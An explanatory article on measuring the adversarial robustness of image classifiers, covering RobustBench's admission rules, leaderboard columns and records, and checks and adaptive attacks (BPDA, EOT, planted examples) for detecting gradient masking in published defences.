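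Finally, a model may not run an optimisation loop while it classifies an image. Defense-GAN (2018) does this when it searches its image generator's possible outputs for the picture most like the input, which it then classifies instead. To get a gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through every step of the search, which is difficult or requires a huge amount of computation. The same condition excludes methods that use optimisation to purify each input, which means trying to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise to the image and remove it over many steps, so they also break the rule that a model must be deterministic.

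Researchers still publish AutoAttack scores for purifiers at RobustBench's budgets. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and claims a gain of 1.67 points over the next-best method on CIFAR-100. Tensor methods usually fit their representation to each image by optimisation. If this one does, its score is the kind the conditions are meant to exclude, and it does not belong in the leaderboard's ranking.

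Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions could discourage research on excluded defences, and promise to relax them once a reliable standard test for those defences exists. The conditions also don't guarantee a good evaluation, since RobustBench accepted the defence by Xiao and colleagues even though AutoAttack works poorly on it.

### From submission to listing

A researcher first runs RobustBench's benchmark function, which loads the test images, runs AutoAttack and saves the clean and robust accuracy to a file. According to the README by Croce and colleagues, the researcher fills in the rest of the file by hand, including the architecture, any additional training data and the robust accuracy reported in the model's paper. The researcher then sends the claimed results to the maintainers through a form on GitHub. The method also needs a public paper, though a preprint is enough.

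The maintainers repeat the AutoAttack run on their own research groups' machines, so they need the model's weights. An author who doesn't want to publish the weights can email them privately, and the model then appears on the leaderboard but not in the Model Zoo, RobustBench's collection of downloadable models. In 2021, Croce and colleagues also allowed temporary entries without weights if the authors had run AutoAttack themselves. They said they would mark these entries as unverified and reserved the right to remove them if the weights never arrived.

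The repeat run can expose a coding mistake or a false claim, but not a weakness in AutoAttack, because an attack that fails on the author's computer will also fail on the maintainers' computers. Finding such a weakness takes a different attack, usually from an outsider who has the model's weights. In 2021 the Model Zoo had 39 of the 63 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so anyone who wanted to attack the other 24 had to find the weights elsewhere. A model with private weights may keep its high score partly because few people can attack it.

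The software's automatic tests check less than the maintainers do. One checks whether a model exceeds 70% clean accuracy on 200 images, and another whether its clean accuracy on all 10,000 matches the recorded figure. These tests would detect the wrong weights or badly scaled pixels, but would miss a change that affected only robust accuracy.

### The tracks

RobustBench keeps a separate ranking, or track, for each combination of dataset and threat model. These were the leading adversarial entries in the README by Croce and colleagues, in a copy from about August 2025:

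| Track | Budget | Test images | Top robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 10,000 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 5,000 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, too many for a compute-intensive attack, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every model. Entrants may choose their own image resolution, but the perturbation limit stays at 4/255 per pixel, so the attacker can change more values when a model takes larger images. Croce and colleagues treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture.

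Other tracks involve no attacker and measure accuracy under common corruptions such as fog, averaged over 15 types at five levels of severity. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the README scores 73.46% on corruptions and 0% under $\ell_\infty$ attack, so a high score on one is little evidence of a high score on the other.

### Reading an entry

In *Initial Query*, Carlini pasted the whole CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard into a question for a language model, apparently in 2024. This copy has all the columns, while the README's table is shorter. The entry for a network by Kang and colleagues (2021) shows what each column is for.

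| Column | Kang and colleagues | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.73% | Clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 71.28% | Result of the standard suite |
| Best known robust accuracy | 64.20% | Lowest result of any accepted evaluation |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Yes | AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples |
| Extra data | Yes | Training used images from outside CIFAR-10 |
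| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16, Neural ODE block | Type and size of network |
| Venue | NeurIPS 2021 | Where the paper appeared |
| Footnotes | Based on a model by Rebuffi and colleagues; a transfer attack from that model gave the 64.20% | Source of the lower figure, and other caveats |

RobustBench ranks models by best known accuracy. Kang and colleagues' model came 12th in this copy, but by AutoAttack accuracy it would have been first, just ahead of the leader's 71.07%. The README's single robust accuracy column also gives the best known figure. An earlier version of the website, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from around the turn of 2020–21, also had only one column, which listed Xiao and colleagues' model at 18.50%. Carlini's copy still gives 18.50% for AutoAttack, but lists a best known accuracy of 7.40% next to it.

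For most models the two figures are identical. Of the copy's 95 entries, which include an undefended network for comparison, only 14 have a best known accuracy lower than their AutoAttack accuracy. In 12 of those, the lower figure came from the entrants' own, more thorough evaluation, and the difference was at most 0.37 points. The other two, the models by Kang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, have differences of 7.08 and 11.10 points. When the figures match, the table doesn't show whether several people attacked the model and failed to lower its score or nobody tried.

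Those two models are also the only ones with the "potentially unreliable" mark, which depends on how the separate attacks performed. Another 32 entries have "Unknown" in that column, which does not mean that their evaluations are reliable. Most of these entries are older, so the maintainers probably evaluated them before the software had the warning.

The extra data column is easy to misread. The leading entry in Carlini's copy has a cross there, meaning no extra data, but according to its footnote, training used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set. The maintainers presumably don't count such images because the generators learned from CIFAR-10 itself. Comparing two training methods therefore requires reading the footnotes as well as the column.

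The architecture column shows how large a network is. WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design, and 267 million parameters. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a median clean accuracy of 99.44% for ten top CIFAR-10 models without adversarial training. The leading robust model in the README has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so it makes about eleven times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

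Some footnotes matter for interpreting the score. Seven entries use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which allows the attacker slightly smaller changes than 8/255. Another footnote gives a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% for a model by Zhang and colleagues. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so at most 40 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. Hardly any other score on the board is as certain, but the model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

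### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

The record robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from about 66% in 2020 to about 74% in 2024. Gowal and colleagues held the record in October 2020, and Rebuffi and colleagues held it in March 2021. Wang and colleagues took it in 2023 with *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and Peng and colleagues took it later that year. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it again in 2024 with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

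| Date | Record holder | Best known robust accuracy | Network | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated |
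| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated |

AutoAttack alone gave 65.88% for the first of these models, and Gowal and colleagues broke one more image by adding another attack.

They entered several networks, so the effects of size and data can be separated. With extra real images, their WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76%, and the much larger WideResNet-70-16 scored about three points higher. Without the extra images, the WideResNet-70-16 reached only 57.14%, so the images added almost nine points, far more than the increase in size did.

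Generated images could replace most of the real ones. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with one million generated images and no extra real ones, and it reached 64.20%. That is seven points above the comparable network from 2020, but they also changed how they augmented the training images, so the generated images don't account for the whole gain. Later in 2021, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million generated images.

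Wang and colleagues used half as many images, 50 million, but generated them with a newer diffusion model, and the same type of network gained 4.6 points. Even their WideResNet-28-10, trained with 20 million images, reached 67.31%, higher than the best known accuracy of any model from before 2023. Image quality seems to have mattered more than quantity here. Peng and colleagues then modified the network's architecture and gained another 0.38 points, or 38 test images.

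Bartoldson and colleagues studied the trade-off systematically. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E'$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how closely the images' statistics match those of real images.

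A simpler fit, done separately for each image generator, estimated how best to divide training computation between network size and dataset size. With the worst images, ten times more computation was best used by making the network about 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With good images the factors were 3.6 and 2.7, because better images made enlarging the dataset more worthwhile. By these estimates, earlier record holders had used their computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues scored about a point higher than Wang and colleagues with the same amount of training computation and a network a third of the size. This network appears to be the WideResNet-82-8 that the README lists at 71.59%.

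The remaining two points took a larger network, 300 million images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Attacking each batch in ten steps makes an adversarial training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also roughly what people scored on the attacked images in a small study they ran. They estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, around a billion times more than their largest run, so both the ceiling and the computation needed to reach it can only be rough guesses. Their practical conclusion that more computation alone won't solve the problem would still hold even if either estimate were far off.

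### Published scores above 73.71%

Some higher scores reported in papers have not become records on the board. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified models that others had trained. Their method replaces any value inside the network that is close to its average with that average, and leaves other values unchanged. They reported the highest AutoAttack accuracy on four of RobustBench's tracks, but the README ranks all four modified models below the originals.

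| Track | Original model | MeanSparse, in the paper | MeanSparse, in the README |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

Croce and colleagues don't explain the lower figures in their README. Its column lists the best known accuracy, so the most likely reason is that a stronger attack succeeded where AutoAttack had failed. This is plausible because no gradient passes through a value that the method has replaced. Amini and colleagues also chose the width of the blocked range that gave the highest measured robustness, which can favour a setting because it hinders the attack. The admission conditions require gradients to be non-zero only "in general", so they didn't exclude the models.

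A later result looks sounder. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, using 50 million generated images and an established form of adversarial training. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes over the data. A larger one reached 72.17% after the same number and 74.97% after 10,000, so longer training produced much of the gain.

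Wu and colleagues claimed an improvement of 3.9 points because they compared their model's 74.97% with the 71.07% of Peng and colleagues. Against 73.71%, the improvement is 1.26 points. They also picked some training settings by their AutoAttack accuracy on the test images, which may have inflated the score by a few tenths of a point. The model is a conventional adversarially trained one, with no unusual component that would hinder AutoAttack. But the README copy from about August 2025 doesn't list it, so the 74.97% rests on their own run. Entry is voluntary, so the top of the leaderboard is only the best score among submitted models.

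## Checking that a high score is not a failed attack

Leaderboards count an image as robust if every attack on it fails, whether the model is hard to fool or the attacks aren't working properly. Evaluators can often tell these cases apart with simple tests. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist of such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, each of which would have exposed several evaluations they knew to be wrong. Three of the tests take little compute and follow directly from the definition of robust accuracy.

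### Enlarge the budget

True robust accuracy can't rise as the attacker's budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and it must eventually fall to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same plain grey. The model gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so accuracy is at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy is 0% for every model that uses at least two labels.

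The evaluator repeats the attack at increasing budgets and plots the accuracy. If accuracy rises, or levels off above zero, the attack is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. The evaluator then repairs the attack at the large budget, where accuracy should be zero, before returning to 8/255. PGD and APGD need a separate run for each budget. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator can sort the images by the distances the attack finds.

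### Run more steps

True robust accuracy doesn't depend on how long an attack runs. If doubling the number of steps lowers the measured accuracy, the shorter run stopped too early, and the evaluator should keep adding steps until the accuracy stops falling. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some models have needed a million. They also point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

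However, a flat curve can also mean that the attack is failing. If the gradient is exactly zero, the image never changes, and accuracy is the same after 10,000 steps as after ten. The evaluator should therefore check that an attack with many steps fools the model on more images than a single-step attack does. If it doesn't, plotting the loss for one image at every step helps show why. A loss that jumps back and forth suggests that the steps are too large.

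### Compare with attacks that know less

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack in use is not the best available, and masked gradients are a likely reason.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same success rate may break different images. They suggest trying a search without gradients, a transfer attack from a similar model (for example, the same network without its defence), and at least 10,000 samples of random noise per image. The evaluator then tries to find out why the gradients failed on the images that only the weaker attack broke.

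Carmon and colleagues' model passes this check, because Square Attack breaks fewer of its images than targeted APGD does. Xiao and colleagues' model and Kang and colleagues' model both fail it. On Kang and colleagues' model, a transfer attack did better than all of AutoAttack.

Comparing Square Attack with a gradient attack is less useful for randomised models. Gradient-free attacks do badly on these models, so Square Attack may do worse even when the gradients are poor. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random values first. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

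### AutoAttack's automatic warnings

The developers of AutoAttack built some of these ideas into the software's warnings, which the README copy on Ecosyste.ms dates to September 2021. Four of them matter most here:

| Warning | What triggers it | What to do next | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The same image gives different outputs on repeated runs | Use the "rand" version | Whether averaging over random draws is enough |
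| Zero gradients | The gradient is zero for some images | Find the layer responsible and substitute a smooth one | Gradients that are non-zero but point the wrong way |
| Optimisation at inference | The model runs an optimisation loop while classifying | Write an attack that takes the loop into account | How far the score is from the truth |
| Square Attack finds extra errors | Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed | Run Square Attack for longer, or design an attack for the model | Models on which Square Attack fails too |

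The first three warnings correspond to RobustBench's conditions for entry, so a model that meets the conditions should trigger none of them. For an admitted model, only the fourth warning, about Square Attack, tests the attack's result. RobustBench uses a similar comparison to mark entries as potentially unreliable.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that finding adversarial examples without gradients is harder and takes more computation. Square Attack can therefore easily fail on the same images as the gradient attacks, in which case the comparison gives no warning.

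*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) presents models that come close to this. They are fully differentiable, so they contain no obvious obstacle to computing gradients, but they still mask their gradients. The training method never failed on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Square Attack was partly effective against individual models, but it failed against a simple randomised ensemble of several. By the paper's estimate, such ensembles come close to the best AutoAttack accuracies on all three datasets. The randomness warning should appear for such an ensemble, but it directs users to the "rand" version, which doesn't include Square Attack.

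### Look inside the attack

The checks described so far compare final results, whereas Pintor and colleagues recorded what a gradient attack does at each step. They wanted tests that software could run automatically, because researchers had mostly neglected the 2019 checklist. Thirteen defences published after the checklist turned out to be less robust than first reported.

They defined six indicators, each with a repair:

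| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Skip the faulty layer when computing the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example, then returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
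| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Use a closer substitute or a different loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the budget | Change the loss |

For the second indicator, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_s$ at $s=100$ random points within a distance of 0.001, and then takes

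$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

If $V$ is 0.1 or more, the loss is so uneven that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the points around it. The fourth indicator automatically checks whether the run had enough steps. Suppose the best loss improved by 8 over a run, including 0.2 in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 2.5% of the improvement, above the 1% threshold, so the run was too short.

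The evaluator tests the first two indicators on ten images before starting the full attack, since attacking thousands of images with useless gradients is pointless. The evaluator checks the next three using the record of the attack. If none of them explains a failure, the evaluator tries the unconstrained attack on ten images. For the last two repairs, a person has to work out a loss or substitute better suited to the particular model.

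Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but does not return it, was a new discovery. The PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of Xiao and colleagues' defence, the attack discarded a successful example on 23% of the images. AutoAttack has a related problem when used for transfer attacks. If it finds no adversarial example on the first model, it returns the unaltered image, which does not test the second model's robustness.

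Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They repeated the original evaluation, ran the two forms of APGD separately, and then repaired the original attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
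| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Defensive distillation, for instance, trains a network to make such confident predictions that the gradients vanish. The first indicator detected this, and computing the loss from the logits reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%. APGD with cross-entropy had the same fault as the original attack. The DLR loss avoided that fault but was much less effective than cross-entropy against both defences with a detector.

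Two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators, which is some evidence against constant false alarms. But most of the seven defences were included because others had already shown their evaluations to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the indicators would catch an error that nobody knew about. The repaired attack on Xiao and colleagues' defence still triggered two indicators, which suggests that the 9% accuracy was too high. The defence's best known accuracy on RobustBench is slightly lower, though that figure covers the full test set.

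A second experiment is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six other robust models, and all six triggered the last indicator. For five of them, the unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images, depending on the model and the loss. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

For these five models, that conclusion seems too strong. An attack that fails without a budget clearly has a fault, but the fault may not matter at 8/255, where the search covers a much smaller region. Pintor and colleagues did not show that repairing the attacks would lower the scores. Two RobustBench models, by Kang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, have a best known accuracy far below their AutoAttack score, but neither is among the five. The attack almost certainly wasn't working on the sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues. The model's accuracy was 90% under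 both forms of APGD, and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images.

### Plant an adversarial example

An evaluator can also give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the model so that an adversarial example must exist, then check whether the attack finds one. They call this a binarization test, because the altered model has only two classes. For each test image, it works as follows:

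1. The evaluator makes slightly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the budget and others exactly on its edge.
2. The original network, without its last layer, converts all the copies into features, the internal values that the last layer uses to choose a label.
3. The evaluator trains a new last layer to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. If it can't separate them perfectly, the evaluator skips this image.
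4. The new layer goes on top of the old network. The original image now belongs to the inner class, so every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget.
5. The evaluator runs the original attack on this new model with its original settings, and records whether it succeeds.

Most of the network stays the same, so whatever hindered the attack before will probably hinder it again. The evaluator also rescales the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old layer's, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

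The test is informative only if the planted examples are hard to find by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random changes, about as many as the number of queries the attack makes to the model. For a 100-step PGD attack, that means 100 random points. If random changes often succeed too, the test is too easy.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The evaluator then plants examples that the detector accepts for the attack to find. But the detector may reject hardly anything on this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. A second version of the test instead plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find those. An attack has to pass both versions.

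Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with weak evaluations, all claiming robustness under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. The attacks that broke the defences passed the test, so it doesn't reject every attack.

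If an attack fails the test, it provides no good evidence of robustness, though the model could still be robust. The evaluator should strengthen the attack until it passes and then run it on the original model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the test missed two weak evaluations. An attack may find the planted example because separating two artificial classes is easier than the original task.

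The test also needs adapting to unusual models. For example, if a classifier compares an image with its nearest neighbours, the new last stage has to do the same. Adapting the test may be impossible for some models that classify with an image generator.

### Screen the model before the attack

All of this takes time, so a quick screen that picked out suspicious models before any attack would be useful. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, proposes one as part of a larger testing framework. Its main signal is the average length of the loss gradient over $N$ test images:

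$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y_i)\big\rVert_2.$$

Talluri treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of gradient masking. The other two signs are a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient sensitivity to noise above 0.1. The full screen flags a model if at least two of the three exceed their thresholds.

A separate score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), estimates robustness from unaltered images. It uses the features from the layer before the last and compares the average distance between class centres, $d_{\text{inter}}$, with the average distance of images from their own class centre, $d_{\text{intra}}$:

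$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

Negative values count as zero. If the centres are 10 units apart and images lie 3 units from their own centre, the score is 0.7. Talluri interprets scores above 0.7 as high robustness and scores below 0.2 as very low robustness.

Talluri tried the screen on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Eight had gradient values between 0.04 and 0.09. The two above 0.1 were a network by Sehwag and colleagues, at 0.11, and one by Wong and colleagues, at 0.14. RDI ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as their listed robust accuracies. Of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, the full screen detected 92%, the gradient signal alone 75%, and RDI alone 42%.

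These results are much weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how well the thresholds fit data that Talluri had already seen. Talluri chose the RDI thresholds to agree best with AutoAttack on the same ten models, and chose the 0.1 threshold to detect at least 92% of the same 12 set-ups. Talluri acknowledges that all the tests used CIFAR-10 and that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models.

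The gradient signal also seems to be misleading for a common kind of masking. Defensive distillation makes gradients vanish, so its average gradient length would be close to zero, the safest possible reading on this scale. The two flagged models have the lowest robust accuracies of the ten, 60.27% and 43.21%, and nothing in the experiment shows that they mask gradients. A model that is less sure of its answers tends to have larger loss gradients, which could explain both flags.

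Some details are also wrong. The table lists 71.07% for a model by Pang and colleagues, but on RobustBench that figure belongs to Peng and colleagues. The time for a full AutoAttack run is given as about 360 seconds in one place and 5,420 seconds for a large network in another. An evaluator might use the screen to decide which models to examine first, but a model that passes it still needs all the other checks.

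### A claim of 76.63% from September 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a recent paper by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, shows how these checks work on a new claim. The researchers built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards the same rhythm. They trained it first to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images. They used no adversarial examples in training, but reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for RobustBench's leader.

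The oscillators start from random states, so the model can't enter RobustBench, and Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's "rand" version with 20 random draws per gradient. They reported several further checks:

| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| More steps: PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps | 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51%, 76.10% | Close to settling, but still falling |
| Square Attack | 81.81% | Weaker than the white-box attacks, as it should be |
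| Transfer attack from an undefended ResNet-50 | 70.59% | Stronger than the white-box attacks, so the check fails |
| Larger budgets | None; all $\ell_\infty$ tests use 8/255 | Missing |
| Planted example | Not among the five evaluation protocols | Missing |

Habibi and colleagues take the steady fall in accuracy under PGD as a sign that the gradients are informative. The fall does show that the gradients give the attack some useful information. But doubling the steps from 50 to 100 still fooled the model on another 0.41% of the images, so the next test would be 200 steps or more. These runs used only five random draws per gradient, and more draws might also strengthen the attack.

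They also say that Square Attack's weaker result is to be expected if gradients are informative, since the attack doesn't use them. This is weak support when the model is randomised, because randomness hampers gradient-free attacks whether or not the gradients are informative.

The most important result is from the transfer attack, in which an attacker who had never seen the oscillator network reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the headline figure. The model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded could lower that bound further. Even 70.59% is below the 71.29% of the earlier randomised defence that Habibi and colleagues say they beat by 5.34 points.

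Images made on an undefended model did more damage to the oscillator network than white-box attacks did, which is also unusual. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, images made on an undefended copy did almost no damage, while white-box PGD did a great deal. Habibi and colleagues concede that stronger attacks designed for the oscillator network may reduce its accuracy further, but they still present 76.63% as their main result.

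Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03%. The researchers attribute this to a narrow range of settings in which the oscillators keep one another stable. It may also have happened because the two-dimensional version masked its gradients and the four-dimensional version didn't. The transfer attack suggests that masking is at least part of the explanation, but it can't show how much robustness would remain under a better attack.

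### What passing the checks is worth

Each check compares the attack's results with something that must hold for a good attack, so a violation exposes a fault. That fault may hardly affect the score at the normal budget, as with the unconstrained attacks on conventional models. Passing a check rules out only the faults it can detect. Carlini and colleagues describe their own list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on it. For the many models without a certificate close to their score, the best further evidence comes from an attack designed for that model.

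## Re-testing a model with attacks built for it

Researchers design an adaptive attack against one particular defence after studying how that defence works. Under Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attack stops being adaptive once researchers repair the defence, and someone has to design a new attack. On RobustBench, an accepted adaptive attack can lower a model's best known robust accuracy, which decides the model's rank.

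### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own authors, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report these shares in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and examine whether the better practice had made published scores trustworthy. They designed a new attack for each of thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Every defence was substantially less robust than its paper had reported, and most did no better than a baseline model without the defence. The researchers behind twelve of the defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth didn't reply.

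Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences before attacking them and published all the results, so they did not report only their successes. However, they wanted variety and took only one defence from any group that seemed likely to fail in the same way. None of the thirteen is plain adversarial training. The results therefore show that authors' own adaptive tests often miss weaknesses in unusual defences, but provide little evidence about the conventional networks that make up most of RobustBench.

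The original tests were usually weak because the authors had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier attack papers, which described the final attack but not how anyone had found it. They needed no new techniques themselves, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. They sorted what they did into six recurring themes:

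| What made the difference | Defences, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attacking the whole defence at once, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Concentrating on the one or two components that matter | 6 |
| Changing the attack's objective, for example to aim at a chosen class | 6 |
| Replacing a loss that doesn't reflect whether the attack succeeds | 5 |
| Searching with a different method, or for longer | 5 |
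| Noticing that the defence's own adversarial training used a weak attack | 3 |

No theme applied to more than seven defences, and most defences involved at least two themes. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand and that no automatic procedure can replace them.

### Finding and replacing the component that blocks gradients

An evaluator starts by reading the paper and the code, looking for parts that could make the gradient useless. An obvious candidate in the defence by Xiao and colleagues, one of the thirteen, is a step in each layer that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10. The defence passes on 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If the attacker raises the third value by 0.02, it overtakes the second, and the layer now passes on 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0. The gradient at the original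 values does not reflect this large change, because the third value has no effect on the output until it overtakes the second.

If the cause is less obvious, the evaluator can switch off one component of the defence at a time and repeat the attack. If accuracy falls sharply, the component may provide real robustness, or it may only have kept the attack from finding adversarial examples. To check, the evaluator runs the images that fool the reduced model through the complete defence. If they fool it too, the component had kept the attack from finding them.

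The evaluator can also keep the component and replace only its gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. A network with $n$ layers computes

$$f(x) = f^n\big(f^{n-1}(\cdots f^1(x))\big),$$

and its gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the layers. If layer $f^i$ has a derivative of zero, the whole product is zero. The evaluator picks a smooth function $g$ with roughly the same output as $f^i$. The attack runs the real network forward but uses the derivative of $g$ for that layer on the way back. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a layer that cleans the image before classification, $g(x)=x$ often works well enough, because the cleaned image looks much like the original.

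Random components need a different method. If $r$ stands for the model's random choices, the attack follows the gradient of the average output, which it estimates from $n$ separate draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If neither method gives a usable gradient, the evaluator can use a black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks sometimes work better than gradient-based ones, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

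### Choosing a loss that follows the model's decision

An attack with good gradients can still fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Many of the losses in the original evaluations were not consistent, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed an adversarial example.

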